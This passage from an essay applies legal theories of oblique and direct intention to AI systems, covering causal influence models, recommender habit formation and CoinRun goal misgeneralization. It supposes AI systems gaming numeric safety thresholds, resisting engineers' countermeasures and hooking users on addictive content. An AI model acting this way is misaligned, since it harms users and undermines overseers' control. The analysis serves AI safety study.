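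In *Oblique Intention* (1987), a standard discussion, Glanville Williams also counted foresight of certainty as intention, but he classed foresight of a mere probability as recklessness. That seems right if we want to keep intention and recklessness separate, since Sidgwick's definition would class most reckless killers as intentional ones.

The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe thought that Sidgwick's definition led to bad decisions. In *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), she imagined a man who supports a child and must either do something disgraceful or go to prison, which would end his support. If he is as responsible for that foreseen loss of support as he would be for abandoning the child on purpose, he may conclude that the disgraceful act is the lesser evil. Anscombe objected that people who reason this way can justify almost anything to themselves. Her objection has less force in the case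 of the aircraft owner, who faces no such dilemma and could simply choose not to plant the bomb.

Tadros objected that a definition of intention that includes foresight that a result is certain is wider than the ordinary meaning of the word and may confuse jurors. He would define intention narrowly and then list other states of mind that are bad enough for murder.

The authors of the *Model Penal Code* had already done something similar. "Practically certain", the Code's phrase for knowledge, means much the same as "virtually certain". The difference is that in the Code certainty has a grade of its own, so nobody has to pretend that the owner was aiming at the passengers. For murder the boundary hardly matters, because the Code counts both purposeful and knowing killings as murder. (It matters more for offences that require purpose, such as some kinds of market manipulation.)

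English law has no separate grade of fault for the owner. The glossary in the Law Commission's *Homicide Offences Summary of the Consultation Paper* (2026) lists the main fault elements as intention, recklessness and negligence. If the owner's certainty is not intention, it has to be recklessness, which also covers someone who took a much smaller risk.

The question may soon matter more because the Law Commission proposes to divide murder into a first degree, for people who intended to kill, and a second degree, for those who intended only serious injury. The mandatory life sentence would apply only to the first, so whether the aircraft owner received it would depend on whether his certainty that people would die counted as an intention to kill. According to the Law Commission's *Law of homicide* (2026), a final report should follow in 2028.

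Calling both states of mind "intention" makes sense if we only want to know how much to blame the owner. It is less useful for predicting what he will do. Suppose the insurer offers to buy the aircraft at its full insured value. An owner who wants only the money sells it, but an owner who hates one of the passengers still plants the bomb.

### The same explosion with other thoughts behind it

We can move the owner through all four grades of the Code by changing what he wants and what he is aware of. In the last three versions, he sets the bomb to go off at night while the aircraft is parked in its hangar.

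| Grade | Death as an end | Death as a means | Death as a by-product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | He hates a passenger and plants the bomb to kill her | He has insured a passenger's life and needs her to die | – |
| Knowledge | – | – | He wants the value of the aircraft and is practically certain that everyone on board will die |
| Recklessness | – | – | He knows that mechanics sometimes work late in the hangar, and takes the chance |
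| Negligence | – | – | It never crosses his mind that anyone might be in the hangar, though it should have |
| No fault as to the death | – | – | A burglar has broken into the locked hangar and is asleep in the cabin, which nobody could have expected |

Establishing that a death was a by-product rules out purpose but shows nothing else about the owner's fault. Investigators who establish that he acted purposely still don't know whether he would have accepted money to stop.

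The empty cells rest on the assumption that nobody can aim at a death without being aware of it. That assumption seems reasonable for the owner but less so for a trained AI system, which might have learned to cause a harm because it leads to reward, without having anything we would call a "conscious object". Its victims' deaths would be a means to that reward, but it is unclear whether the Code's definition of purpose would apply.

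In 1955, Jack Gilbert Graham insured his mother's life and put a bomb in her suitcase. It destroyed a United Airlines flight over Colorado and killed all 44 people on board. His mother's death was a means of collecting the insurance, and the other 43 deaths were side effects. Colorado tried him only for killing his mother.

In England, the owner who takes a chance on the mechanics would be guilty of manslaughter, and so, probably, would the owner who never thinks of them. Under present law, someone who causes a death by committing an objectively dangerous crime, such as setting off a bomb, can be guilty of manslaughter even if they never saw the danger. The Law Commission proposes to require that the person intended some injury or was reckless about causing it. The thoughtless owner would then not be guilty of this kind of manslaughter. To convict him of manslaughter, prosecutors would have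 to prove that he was grossly negligent and owed a duty of care to the person who died.

### Ashton's definition, and a bomb that probably won't explode

Ashton turned the aircraft case into a small mathematical model. The owner either plants the bomb or goes shopping. If he plants it, it may explode. If it explodes, the insurer may pay and the people on board may die. The owner gets 100 units of utility if the insurer pays, 1 if he goes shopping, and some negative number *k* if the passengers die. In the simplest version, planting the bomb makes all of these outcomes certain, so it is worth 100 + *k*. He plants it if the deaths lower his utility by less than 99 units.

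Ashton applied two existing formal definitions of direct intention to this model, and neither counted the deaths as intended. (Both rely on counterfactuals, as the usual mathematical tests for direct intention do.) He therefore added a definition of oblique intention. Suppose that an agent takes an action in order to bring about some intended outcome, and that *C* is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for "virtually certain". The agent obliquely intends a separate outcome if at least one of these holds:

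- P(side effect | action) > *C*
- P(side effect | action and intended outcome) > *C*

The vertical bar means "given". The side effect must be very likely either if the agent acts, or if the agent acts *and gets what it wants*.

The second condition follows a phrase in a Home Office draft bill, under which a person intends a result if they know that it would ordinarily occur if they succeeded in their purpose. Ashton's example is an unreliable bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding. Everything else about the case stays the same, so if it explodes, the insurer pays and everyone dies. Then:

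- P(deaths | bomb) = 0.015
- P(deaths | bomb and payout) = 0.015 / 0.015 = 1

The deaths are very unlikely, so the first condition fails for every sensible *C*. But the plan cannot succeed without killing everyone, so the second condition holds for every *C*, and the owner obliquely intends the deaths.

This seems right to me as a description of the owner, and it brings oblique intention into line with direct intention, for which the odds have never mattered. A sniper who takes a nearly impossible shot at an enemy still intends to kill him. The model also supports it. Planting the unreliable bomb is worth 0.015 × (100 + *k*), which is more than the value of a day's shopping only if *k* is above about −33. An owner who plants it must therefore care less about the passengers than some owners who would plant a reliable one.

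The courts' wording would probably not treat him as intending the deaths. The *Woollin* direction and the *Model Penal Code* both refer to what the defendant's conduct is certain to cause, and planting this bomb will almost certainly cause nothing. Under the Code he would be reckless, but a reckless killing can also be murder if it shows extreme indifference to human life. The definition the Law Commission recommended in 2006 also covers only virtually certain consequences of the person's action, and it omits the draft bill's clause about success.

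Ashton's definition implies that the owner obliquely intends not to go shopping, which Ashton himself calls slightly strange. More seriously, neither condition depends on whether the action made any difference. Suppose a trader bets that a bank will fail. If the bet pays off, the bank's customers are certain to suffer, so under the definition the trader obliquely intends their losses, even if the bet had no effect on the bank. Criminal courts avoid this problem because they require separate proof that the defendant caused the harm. Engineers who use the definition on its own would need to add that requirement.

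The definition also uses the agent's utility function only to establish that the agent intended something. This helps with a trained system, because engineers who know what it was trying to do and can estimate the consequences do not need to find out how much weight it gave those consequences.

### A long shot that would kill everyone

Suppose an AI system maintains a company's steel bridges with the objective of minimizing rust. It comes up with a microbe that would remove the oxygen from the atmosphere. It estimates that the microbe has a one in a thousand chance of spreading and will otherwise die harmlessly in the soil. The system's objective doesn't refer to people, and it would be met just as well if everyone could learn to live without oxygen.

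This case has the same structure as the unreliable bomb. The chance of human extinction is 0.1% if the system releases the microbe and close to 100% if its plan succeeds. Under the *Woollin* direction the system does not intend to kill, and under the Code it does not act knowingly, but under Ashton's second condition it obliquely intends everyone's death.

Now suppose the system plans instead to paint the bridges with a new coating. The coating will almost certainly work, but there is a one in a thousand chance that making it will release something that kills everyone, whether or not the coating works. The overall chance of extinction is the same, but Ashton's definition does not count these deaths as intended, because the plan can easily succeed without them. Both plans are indefensible, and anyone who cares only about the expected number of deaths should see no difference between them.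 Is there any reason to use different words for them?

I think there is, because the two dangers change in opposite directions as the system improves. A more capable system would be better at making the microbe spread, so that plan would become more lethal. It would presumably also be better at making the coating without accidents, so that plan would become safer. The system's reasons to cooperate would also differ. If engineers install a safety valve in the coating factory, they don't interfere with the system's goal. If they develop a treatment that kills the microbe, they defeat its plan, so it has a reason to stop them. We can't learn any of this from an estimate of 0.1%.

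If an AI system has a plan that is unlikely to succeed, we should not classify the plan as merely reckless based only on the overall chance of harm. We should also ask what happens to people if the plan works.

### What "virtually certain" means to a machine that calculates

No English court has put a number on virtual certainty. Judges have rejected "substantial risk" and "highly probable" as too weak, and Lord Bridge accepted a probability "little short of overwhelming". This works fairly well for human defendants, who rarely put numbers on probabilities either. Ashton's *C* has to be a number, but he does not specify it.

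A machine that forecasts carefully may be less certain than a person who doesn't. Suppose an AI system plants the aircraft bomb. It estimates a 2% chance that the detonator will fail, a 3% chance that security staff will find the bomb, and a 0.1% chance that everyone will survive an explosion. It therefore puts the chance of deaths at 0.98 × 0.97 × 0.999, or about 95%. A human owner who plants the same bomb never thinks about security staff and is sure that the passengers will die. If *C* is 0.99, the owner obliquely intends the deaths under Ashton's first condition and the system doesn't, although both planted the bomb for the same reason.

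The courts' phrase "barring some unforeseen intervention" doesn't obviously help, because the system had given each of these interventions a probability, so none was unforeseen. Ashton's second condition does help, because if the insurer pays, the detonator worked and nobody found the bomb, and the chance that people died is then 99.9%.

An optimizer can also exploit an exact threshold. If engineers forbid a system to take any action with more than a 99% chance of killing someone, it may choose one with a 98% chance, or give the victims a random chance of escape that brings the figure just below the limit. A person who tried this would look ridiculous in court, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring permitted action might do it routinely, without aiming to evade the rule. A rule for machines therefore needs a much lower threshold than a rule for convicting people, and probably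 needs to weigh the size of the harm as well.

The hardest problem is deciding whether to consider the probability of a death for each act or for all of them together. Suppose one AI system drives a fleet of cars that makes ten million trips a day, and each trip has a one in a hundred million chance of killing someone. A death on any particular trip is very unlikely, but over a year the system should expect about 36 deaths, and the chance of none is negligible. Human car makers and bridge builders are in a similar position. They too can be almost sure that someone will die, so the reason we don't call them murderers must be that what they do is justified. The Code's definition of recklessness covers only unjustifiable risks, but its definition of knowledge doesn't mention justification. So once we add the trips together, the fleet's operator needs a defense that it did not need for any single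 trip.

We naturally judge human drivers' trips separately, because a different person makes the decisions on each one. In the fleet, the same policy controls every car, and its engineers can estimate before deployment how many people the cars will kill in a year. Lawyers would have to decide which trips to count together before they could say whether the system was certain to kill anyone.

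## A video recommender that keeps people watching: the counterfactual test in mathematics

A company's video app uses a recommender, a program that chooses what each user sees next, and the company instructs it to maximize the minutes people watch. A few months later, many users open the app before they get out of bed and wish they didn't. The company's instructions did not mention habits. Did the recommender aim to form these habits, or were they only a side effect of what it was doing?

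The recommender's certainty that habits would form can matter for oblique intention, but it doesn't help establish direct intention, which depends on an agent's reasons. A recommender is a useful example because engineers can, at least in theory, calculate its reasons as a number.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes agreement on a formal definition of intention as an open problem, and recalls that Shoham and Leyton-Brown, in a book on multiagent systems, called the attempt to find one "the road to hell". Logicians struggle to write rules for reasoning about intentions that don't count foreseen side effects as intended. If a patient intends to have a tooth drilled and knows that it will hurt, the rules should not imply that the patient intends the pain. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025) argues that even a recent theory modeled on solutions to a similar problem about knowledge counts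 too many side effects as intended. The counterfactual test starts from what the agent stands to gain.

### The recommender as a diagram

Francis Rhys Ward, Matt MacDermott, Francesco Belardinelli, Francesca Toni and Tom Everitt state that test mathematically in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. They use a *causal influence model*, a diagram with equations. A square stands for the agent's decision, circles for the things that the decision or chance affects, and a diamond for the agent's utility. An arrow means that one thing depends on another. Each circle and diamond has an equation that calculates its value from the shapes whose arrows lead into it and from outside factors that stand for luck. A *setting* gives every outside factor a value. The square has no equation until the agent picks a policy. The model then gives the probability of every outcome and the agent's expected utility.

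Ward and colleagues adapt their main example from *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Evans and Kasirzadeh, 2021). Half the users like comedy and half like drama, and the recommender can tell which. It can show a comedy, a drama or something addictive. People watch if the video suits their taste or is addictive, and the recommender scores 1 if they watch and 0 if they don't. Giving people what they like and showing everyone addictive videos are therefore equally good policies for the recommender.

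### Closing the gap

Suppose that the recommender shows addictive videos. To find out why, we compare this policy with an alternative that it could have followed. Let *Y* be a set of outcomes and *EU* the recommender's expected utility. The central condition is:

*EU*(actual policy) ≤ *EU*(alternative policy, with *Y* guaranteed)

To guarantee *Y*, we set each variable in it to the value it would have had under the actual policy. We then calculate all the other variables under the alternative policy, using those fixed values of *Y*. An agent usually expects less utility from an alternative than from the policy it chose. If guaranteeing *Y* closes that gap, then getting *Y* was the agent's reason for its choice.

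The agent intends an outcome if some alternative and some set *Y* containing that outcome meet the condition, and no smaller part of *Y* would meet it. This last requirement, *minimality*, excludes side effects. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and also destroys Alice's car. If someone guaranteed him both the money and the ruined car, he would have no reason to light the fire. Guaranteeing the money alone would be enough to remove his reason, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

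The test allows sets of outcomes because testing one outcome at a time can miss what a person intends. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) imagine a man named Louis who plants a bomb at a lunch table because he wants both of the people eating there dead. If one death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to kill the other, so testing each death separately would imply that he intended neither. Only guaranteeing both deaths removes his reason to plant it, so both belong to the smallest set that passes the test.

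The result also depends on which alternative the addictive policy is compared with. If the alternative is showing everyone comedies, which half the users would switch off, the addictive policy scores 1 and the comedies score one half. Guaranteeing that people watch would close the gap, so the recommender intends them to watch. If the alternative is giving people what they like, both policies score 1, and the recommender has no reason to prefer the addictive one. There is no gap to close, so the smallest set that meets the condition is the empty set.

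Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept this kind of dependence, and let whoever applies their definition choose the *reference set* of alternatives. In their example, a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative is not working, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If it is another job at the same pay that would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress her.

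### The user who falls asleep

Ward and colleagues built on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, which has two steps. First, the agent must intend to affect a variable, in roughly the sense just described. Second, the outcome it intends is the best value it thinks the variable could take.

The second step causes a problem. Suppose that users sometimes fall asleep with the app running, and that the recommender earns more from a sleeping user than from anyone awake but cannot influence who falls asleep. Because a sleeping user is the best possible result, Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition implies that the recommender intends users to fall asleep with the app running, which it cannot bring about. The definition also implies that the recommender does not intend to keep awake users watching, even though that is the purpose of its policy.

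Ward and colleagues drop the requirement that the outcome be the best, and apply the guarantee setting by setting. If the user falls asleep, the app keeps running whatever the recommender shows, so a guarantee changes nothing and minimality removes those settings. If an awake user would have switched off a comedy, the guarantee closes the gap between the comedy and the recommender's actual choice. The recommender therefore intends to keep awake viewers and has no intentions about sleepers. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision was an actual cause of that outcome, at least in the agent's own model of the world.

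The revised definition seems a clear improvement. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner felt that someone who buys a lottery ticket "hopes" to win but does not intend to. Under the revised definition, a buyer who wins intentionally caused the win, which fits the law's treatment of long shots.

### A habit that pays, a habit that does nothing and a habit that costs

Neither version of the paper's recommender goes beyond one day, so habits have no effect. This invented example adds a second day and uses round numbers. The recommender chooses today's videos for one user and scores a point for every minute he watches today and tomorrow. Addictive videos always give him a habit, and ordinary videos never do.

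Suppose first that the habit increases viewing. Addictive videos bring 60 minutes of viewing today and, through the habit, 60 tomorrow. Ordinary videos bring 60 today and 30 tomorrow. The recommender chooses addictive videos because they total 120 minutes rather than 90. If we guarantee that the habit forms whichever videos the recommender shows, ordinary videos also bring 60 minutes tomorrow, and the gap closes. With nothing guaranteed, the gap remains, so the habit is the smallest set of outcomes we can guarantee to close it. The recommender therefore intends the habit as a means to more viewing tomorrow.

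The recommender intends today's 60 minutes when its choice is compared with showing nothing today, but not when it is compared with showing ordinary videos, which would have earned those minutes anyway. Showing nothing earns 0 minutes today and 30 tomorrow. Guaranteeing today's minutes would raise that total to 90, and guaranteeing the habit would raise it to 60, but only guaranteeing both would raise it to the 120 that the recommender's choice earns.

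Now suppose the habit adds no watch time. Addictive videos are more gripping and earn 80 minutes today, but the user has only half an hour free tomorrow and will watch for 30 minutes whether or not he has a habit. Addictive videos therefore earn 110 minutes in total, and ordinary videos earn 90. If we guarantee the habit, ordinary videos still earn 90, so the habit is a by-product, even though the recommender was certain that it would form. The recommender intends the 80 minutes, since guaranteeing those brings ordinary videos up to 110.

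A habit can also reduce the time a user spends watching. Suppose that addictive videos get 100 minutes of viewing today, but the habit leaves the user so worn out that he watches for only 20 minutes tomorrow. The recommender still chooses them, because they get 120 minutes in total and ordinary videos get 90. If the user formed the habit whichever videos he saw, ordinary videos would get 60 minutes today and 20 tomorrow, and the gap would grow from 30 minutes to 40.

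| The habit | Addictive videos earn | Ordinary videos earn | Ordinary videos with the habit guaranteed | The habit is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pays | 60 + 60 = 120 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 + 60 = 120 | a means |
| does nothing | 80 + 30 = 110 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 + 30 = 90 | a by-product |
| costs | 100 + 20 = 120 | 60 + 30 = 90 | 60 + 20 = 80 | a by-product |

In every row, the user watches the same kind of video and forms a habit. But suppose the company adds a reminder that breaks habits overnight. If the habit increases watch time, the recommender loses 30 minutes and has an incentive to find videos that make people ignore the reminder. If the habit has no effect on watch time, the recommender has no incentive either way. If the habit reduces watch time, the reminder helps the recommender by increasing it.

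### Reading intentions off the arrows

Engineers can sometimes rule out an intention without any numbers. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the diagram has a path of arrows from the agent's decision, through the outcome, to its utility. When the habit does nothing, an arrow runs from the videos to the habit, but none runs from the habit to anything the recommender scores, so the recommender does not intend the habit.

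Ward and colleagues also prove that for any diagram with such a path, *some* choice of equations makes the agent intend the outcome, but other choices may not. The recommender's diagram is the same whether the habit raises or lowers its utility. A diagram alone can therefore rule out intent but can't establish it.

This path criterion had already appeared in work on instrumental goals. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) defined an *instrumental control incentive* in *Agent Incentives*. Roughly, an agent has this incentive over a variable if being able to choose its influence on that variable separately from its other effects would matter to the agent. They proved that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when it has a path from the decision through the variable to utility. Ward and colleagues conclude from this shared criterion that their notion of intention corresponds to instrumental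 goals.

I think the match is a little looser than that. When the habit lowers the recommender's reward, the recommender still has an instrumental control incentive over the habit, because it would earn 130 instead of 120 if it could show addictive videos and leave the user fresh. But it would use this control to prevent the habit. Evans and Kasirzadeh avoid the problem by saying that an agent has an instrumental goal only if it has the incentive and the particular influence raises its expected reward. A habit that lowers reward fails the second condition, so their verdict agrees with the test for intention.

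### Removing the reason and keeping the harm

If an intention needs a path, perhaps engineers can remove the intention by cutting the path. Everitt and colleagues discuss a recommender that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by making its users' opinions more predictable. They propose to reward it instead for the clicks predicted by a separate model of the users' original preferences. Changing users' opinions would then not increase its reward.

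Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalize the idea. They train an agent only on those effects of its actions that do not pass through a "delicate" part of the world, meaning one that is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate. For our app, this means scoring every video as if no habit had formed. The results depend on which habit we have:

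- The habit that pays stops paying. Addictive videos fall to 60 + 30 = 90, the same as ordinary ones, and the recommender has no reason to prefer them.
- The habit that does nothing is unaffected. Addictive videos still win by 110 to 90 and the user still gets hooked.
- The habit that costs no longer costs anything. Addictive videos rise to 130, and their lead over ordinary ones grows from 30 minutes to 40.

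In the last case, the habit's harm was the only thing that counted against addictive videos, and the new objective leaves that harm out. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent trained in their way may still affect the delicate thing as a side effect. They recommend the method only where the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that influence not aimed at it is unlikely to do harm. They compare this to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone uses it as a mallet. They hypothesize that political opinions may be stable in this way, but a habit that forms whenever people watch certain videos is not.

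The redesign may also not cut the path. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, note that engineers usually train a model of a user's clicks on past data. If people start to react differently to what they see, the data change, the model's predictions change, and the recommender adapts. It may then be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although its diagram looks the same. Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the *original* user would click, and suggested training it on posts offered one at a time. Everitt and Farquhar also co-wrote *Discovering Agents*, which casts doubt on conclusions drawn from such diagrams alone in several of their earlier papers.

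### Who draws the circles

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use a version of the trolley problem to show how much depends on the choice of variables. Someone can pull a lever to send a runaway trolley down a side track, away from five people. The side track loops back to the main one, but a man is standing on the side track, and the trolley will stop when it hits him.

One diagram has separate circles for the trolley hitting the man, the man dying and the trolley stopping. The death and the stop both depend on the hit, and nothing depends on the death. If we guarantee only the death, the trolley still reaches the five, so whoever pulls the lever intends to hit the man but not to kill him. Another diagram has no circle for the hit, and the stop depends on the death. If we guarantee the death, the trolley stops, so whoever pulls the lever intends to kill. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think this second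 diagram suits someone who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him.

The closeness problem arises here too, because what the recommender intends depends on how many circles the diagram has. The potholers who say they meant only to clear the cave mouth are asking for a separate circle for the man's death. If "habit" is a single circle, the recommender intends it whenever it helps keep the user watching. If one circle stands for opening the app tomorrow and another for the misery of not being able to stop, the recommender intends only that the user opens the app. The company's lawyers will probably prefer the second diagram, because it makes the misery unintended.

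*Discovering Agents* recommends that it be clear how to measure and set each variable, and that no value of one variable rule out a value of another. This would stop people from drawing separate circles for a man's death and his no longer being alive. It doesn't help much with the trolley, because people sometimes survive being hit by one, so the hit and the death can still have separate circles.

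A poor choice of circles can even make the definition miss an end. In another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples, a student studies because she wants good grades and a job. She values each at 10 and studying at −1. In the diagram, good grades lead to the job, so if we guarantee the grades, the job follows and she no longer needs to study. The grades alone are therefore the smallest set that works, and the definition implies that she does not intend to get the job. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner fix this by adding a circle for her sense of accomplishment. Ward and colleagues' definition keeps the minimality requirement, so it needs the same fix.

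### What the recommender believes and what it wants

The diagram is also supposed to show what the agent believes about the world. Both papers use an old philosophical example in which Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so agitated that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. In Louis's diagram, the pedestrian and his uncle are different people, so he did not kill his uncle intentionally.

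Many recommenders may lack this kind of picture. A *model-free* system learns by trial and error which choices tend to score well, but not why. It could discover that addictive videos bring in 120 minutes without representing habits. The habit would still explain the extra minutes, but the system's own diagram would have no circle for it, so under the subjective definition the system could not intend the habit.

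*Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) considers a less demanding standard from the legal philosopher R. A. Duff. On this account, someone intends a result if they want it, believe that their action might bring it about, and act because of that belief. This doesn't require planning, so a system trained toward whatever brings about a rewarded result might qualify. But the paper concedes that this may stretch the word "belief" too far. The standard wouldn't settle much about the app anyway, because the company rewards minutes watched, not habits.

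Ward and colleagues' second definition for such cases uses the diagram of the actual world and checks whether the system's behavior changes when someone holds an outcome fixed. They prove that this definition agrees with the subjective one if the system would choose the best policy under every possible change to its environment and switches policies only for a strict gain, conditions that few real systems come close to meeting.

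The test also needs a utility function. Ashton objected that real agents may not maximize anything, and that we may not know what they value. He also noted that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition needs a value for situations that could never occur, such as the aircraft owner receiving an insurance payment for an aircraft that hadn't exploded. For the app, we have to say how long a user would watch tomorrow if he had a habit that no video had given him. We assumed 60 minutes in the example, and the verdict depends on that assumption.

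If we can't tell what a system intends, we could ask what its designers intended. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) adopts Ward and colleagues' definition but assesses intent "at the design level", so that an outcome is intentional if causing it is the reason for the algorithm's architecture. This is a reasonable approach, but the designers' intent can differ from the system's. A company that wanted only to increase viewing time may have built a recommender that intends to make viewing habitual.

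### Telling an end from a means

When the habit raises the score, guaranteeing either the habit or tomorrow's 60 minutes makes ordinary videos score as well as addictive ones, so the test gives the same result for a means and an end. Suppose a rival builds a hostile recommender that scores a point per minute and a bonus of 20 if the user can't stop. Addictive videos score 140 and ordinary ones 90. If we guarantee the habit, ordinary videos score 140 too. So this recommender intends the habit, which is also what we concluded about the one that only counts minutes.

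*Discovering Agents* adds a test for whether an agent values something for itself. We cut that thing off from everything that depends on it and see whether the agent still responds to changes in what causes it. For the app, we first fix the user's viewing time tomorrow at 30 minutes, whether or not they have the habit. Then we swap the videos' effects, so that ordinary videos cause the habit and addictive ones don't.

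For the recommender that counts minutes, both kinds of video have an expected value of 90, before and after the swap. If it always breaks ties in the same way, its choice doesn't change, so the habit is only a means. For the hostile recommender, addictive videos have an expected value of 110 and ordinary ones 90 before the swap, and these values are reversed afterwards. Its choice follows the habit from one kind of video to the other, so the habit is an end, or what Bentham called ultimately intentional.

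A harm can be both an end and a means. The hostile recommender prefers addictive videos by 50 points when the link to tomorrow's minutes is intact and by 20 when it is cut, so 30 of the points come from using the habit as a means. The recommender must also have information about each change before it chooses a policy, since otherwise it would keep doing whatever worked before.

This step also depends on which circles the diagram includes. If the diagram leaves out something that an agent values, the procedure in *Discovering Agents* treats whatever leads to that thing as valuable in itself. Suppose the engineers' diagram covers only one day. The recommender that counts minutes will still try to build the habit, but the diagram shows nothing that depends on the habit, so the engineers have no link to cut. They would conclude that the recommender aims at the habit for its own sake, when it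 does so only to get people to watch tomorrow.

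## A game-playing agent that ignored the coin: whether intention belongs to the policy or to its training

Engineers could read the recommender's utility function from its diagram. A trained system instead has a reward, the score its engineers use to train it, and it may learn to pursue something else. Researchers showed this in 2021 with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin.

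In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on computer-generated levels. It earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else, and in every training level the coin lay at the far right, next to a wall. Once the agent was good at the game, the researchers put the coin in random places, and the agent usually ran past it to the end of the level. It still avoided the enemies and cleared the obstacles, so it had kept its skills but was using them to get to the wrong place, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. Nothing was wrong with the reward, because the agent would have earned it by turning back for the coin.

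Varying the coin's position during training fixed much of the problem. The agents did far better when just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Rohin Shah and colleagues trained an agent with coins placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere in a level.

The standard agent sometimes picked up the coin too, but mostly because the coin was in its way. According to *CoinRun* (2023), it got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. In one level, the standard agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it, with the coin in plain view behind the agent.

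### What moving the coin reveals

During training, an agent pursuing the coin and an agent simply going right would have made the same moves, so nobody could have told them apart by watching. *The Reasons that Agents Act* applies a behavioral definition of intention, based on whether a system changes its behavior when an outcome is guaranteed. Placing the coin in front of the agent comes close to guaranteeing that it gets the coin. The standard agent still heads for the end of the level, so it did not intend to get the coin, while the agent from the more varied training no longer goes to the end, which shows that it did intend to get the coin.

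It is harder to say what the standard agent does intend. Langosco and colleagues tested whether it was heading for the wall by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and every time it went through and kept moving right. Its goal doesn't seem to be reaching the right-hand end either, because it kept jumping when it got there and met a solid wall. Perhaps its goal is to get ever further right, which it can never finish doing. Or perhaps it has no goal, only a habit of pressing right combined with skillful jumping. The behavioral definition can't distinguish these possibilities, because in both cases there is no outcome that, if guaranteed, would make the agent stop.

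Langosco and colleagues have another way to tell a goal from a habit, which is to compare how well two hypotheses predict a system's moves. One is that the system is an agent pursuing some reward, and the other is that it is following a fixed rule. In a small grid world, a policy that went to where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being an agent. The probability was 0.07 for a policy that had memorized a route and got stuck when its starting point moved. The calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

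The coin may have played no part in the agent's decisions. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) reports evidence that a CoinRun agent's internal state does not represent the coin. If so, the agent was more like Bentham's Tyrrel in the version where he never thinks of the king than like someone who passes up the coin for something they like better.

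### Who wanted the coin?

The designers wanted the agent to get the coin and wrote a reward to match. The training process ran the game repeatedly and strengthened whatever tendencies led to coins. The resulting policy runs to the right. Getting the coin was therefore the designers' aim but not the policy's. Whether it was also the training process's aim is disputed.

Training passes the behavioral definition's test for intending the coin, although the policy it produced fails. The definition applies to anything that responds to a changed environment with a new policy, and training does this if researchers change the game and train again. When they scatter the coins, training produces a policy that goes for coins. If they awarded the 10 points whatever the agent did, running right would score no better than standing still, and training would stop producing agents that run right.

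It would be odd to conclude that training has intentions. *The Reasons that Agents Act* concedes that its behavioral definition may ascribe intent to a very wide range of systems, and that the definition suits a system better the more the system resembles a rational agent.

The usual argument that training intends nothing compares it to evolution. Langosco and colleagues note that evolution optimized people for genetic fitness, but people care more about things like food and love than about how many descendants they have. Natural selection had no intentions either, since animals with some traits simply left more descendants. Training likewise rewards an action after the agent takes it, whereas for Bentham a consequence is directly intentional only if the *prospect* of it leads someone to act.

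Failed attempts suggest the same conclusion. One of Ashton's requirements for a definition of intent is that intent should not depend on success, so the owner of the insured aircraft intends to destroy it even if his detonator fails. But a training process in which the agent has never collected a coin has not tried and failed to get one, because training can only reinforce behavior that has already been rewarded.

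Some philosophers think that selection can nevertheless give a thing a purpose. Teleological theories, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* surveys, hold that the contents of mental states depend on functions. They usually take an organ's function to be whatever natural selection, or some similar process, selected it for. On this view, a toad's perceptual state represents small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) extends the idea to language models by treating training as a form of artificial selection, which gives a pattern of weights the function of whatever it did to reduce the model's errors.

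On this view, the circuits that make the CoinRun agent run right are *for* getting coins, because coins are the reason training kept them. An agent that runs past a coin is malfunctioning, like a toad that snaps at a pellet. In *Fodor Against Darwinism*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor says that inferring what a frog has in mind from what its behavior did for its fitness in effect reduces intentionality to selection.

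Selection does seem to explain why the agent runs right, but the function its circuits were selected for is a poor substitute for an intention. Sexual desire exists because it led to children, yet a couple who use contraception are not failing to do what they intend. Someone who predicted the CoinRun agent's behavior from the function of its circuits would have expected it to turn back for the coin, but it did not.

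### The intentional stance

*Dennett's Ark*, in the London Review of Books, describes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's three ways to predict what something will do. We take the *physical stance* toward the weather, which we treat as obeying the laws of physics, and the *design stance* toward a computer, which we expect to do what it was built for. We take the *intentional stance* toward something we treat as a rational believer with goals, and Dennett sometimes extends this even to a thermostat. *Grokking the Intentional Stance* explains that he regards belief as objective but thinks we can discern it only by using the intentional stance, and can confirm it only by that strategy's success. He would therefore not look for a hidden fact about whether it is the policy or its training that really has intentions.

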